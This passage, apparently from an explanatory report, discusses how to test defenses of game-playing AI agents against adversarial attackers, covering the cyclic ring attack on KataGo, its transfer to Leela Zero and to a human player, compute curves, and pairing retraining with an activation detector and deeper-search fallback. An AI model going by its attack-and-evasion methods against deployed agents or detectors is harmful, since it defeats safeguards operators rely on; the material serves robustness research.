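6. **Plot win rate against attacker compute.** Fix the largest budget in advance and report how much compute it takes to reach, say, a 50% win rate.
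7. **Measure the loss against normal opponents,** including some that neither defender used in training.
8. **Give every victim the same compute per move.** If the detector and a second network double the cost of each move, let the retrained victim search twice as much.

The Go experiments show why the attacker's starting point matters. An attacker that began with KataGo's own June 2022 network made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps, while one that began with an early KataGo network found the seki weakness in the passing rule. But forcing a fallback takes an opponent that already plays well. Using a single starting point could therefore miss the most damaging attack on one defense and find it on the other.

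Curves of attacker win rate against training compute matter because progress can be sudden. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search. A tester who stopped early would have called KataGo robust. The 2024 study defines one kind of robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on that amount, because an attack that needs less compute might exist. In a symmetric game like Go, the compute used to train the victim is an upper limit for a 50% win rate, since an attacker could in principle repeat the victim's training and win half the games on average.

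Winning none of 50 games is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 7%, so detecting small differences between defenses takes hundreds of games.

None of these studies meets every requirement on the list. The robot-game study measures the loss against a normal opponent, but gives one win rate for each new blocker and no curve against compute. The two Go studies give the most detail on compute and search, but their attacker uses 600 visits in most matches, while the victim uses anywhere from one visit to ten million. Liu and colleagues' main comparison in RoboSumo reports how well attackers score against each victim, but not how much performance the victims lost in normal play. None of the four studies uses a detector, so none trains an attacker to trigger one.

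### Using both defenses together

Retraining and detection can complement each other. Retraining removes the exploits that are easiest to find, and the attackers it produces are useful examples for fitting the detector. The detector can then be used to look for the exploits that remain. It needs to be fitted after retraining, because retraining changes the victim's activations and a detector fitted to the old network would be unreliable on the new one.

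The fallback also has to suit the attacks that remain after retraining. The masked runner would be a poor choice because it can't see a body on the ground and so can't step around it.

In Go, a more promising fallback is the same retrained network with more search. Suppose the nine-round victim plays at 512 visits and switches to 4,096 after an alarm. If the alarm came early enough, the new attacker's win rate might fall from 81% toward 4%. If 3% of normal games triggered the switch from the first move, normal games would average about 620 visits per move. Giving the retrained victim 620 visits in every game, without a detector, would use the same compute but probably help much less.

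Setting off the alarm would make this victim stronger, so an attacker could gain from it only by using up the victim's clock. But the last attacker in the nine-round series won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, so deeper search protects against only some attackers. An attacker trained against the combined agent would learn attacks that still work against the deeper search.

The 2024 study suggests another combination but does not test it. "Stateful" defenses would update the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it, which is the stage that takes attackers the most effort. The cyclic attacker needed about a million practice games. A company that runs its own agent might notice one customer playing that many strange games and change the agent before the training finished.

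It would not help if attackers can practice on their own copy, as they can with KataGo, and it would not stop an attack that carries over from another system. The cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, without training against it. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.
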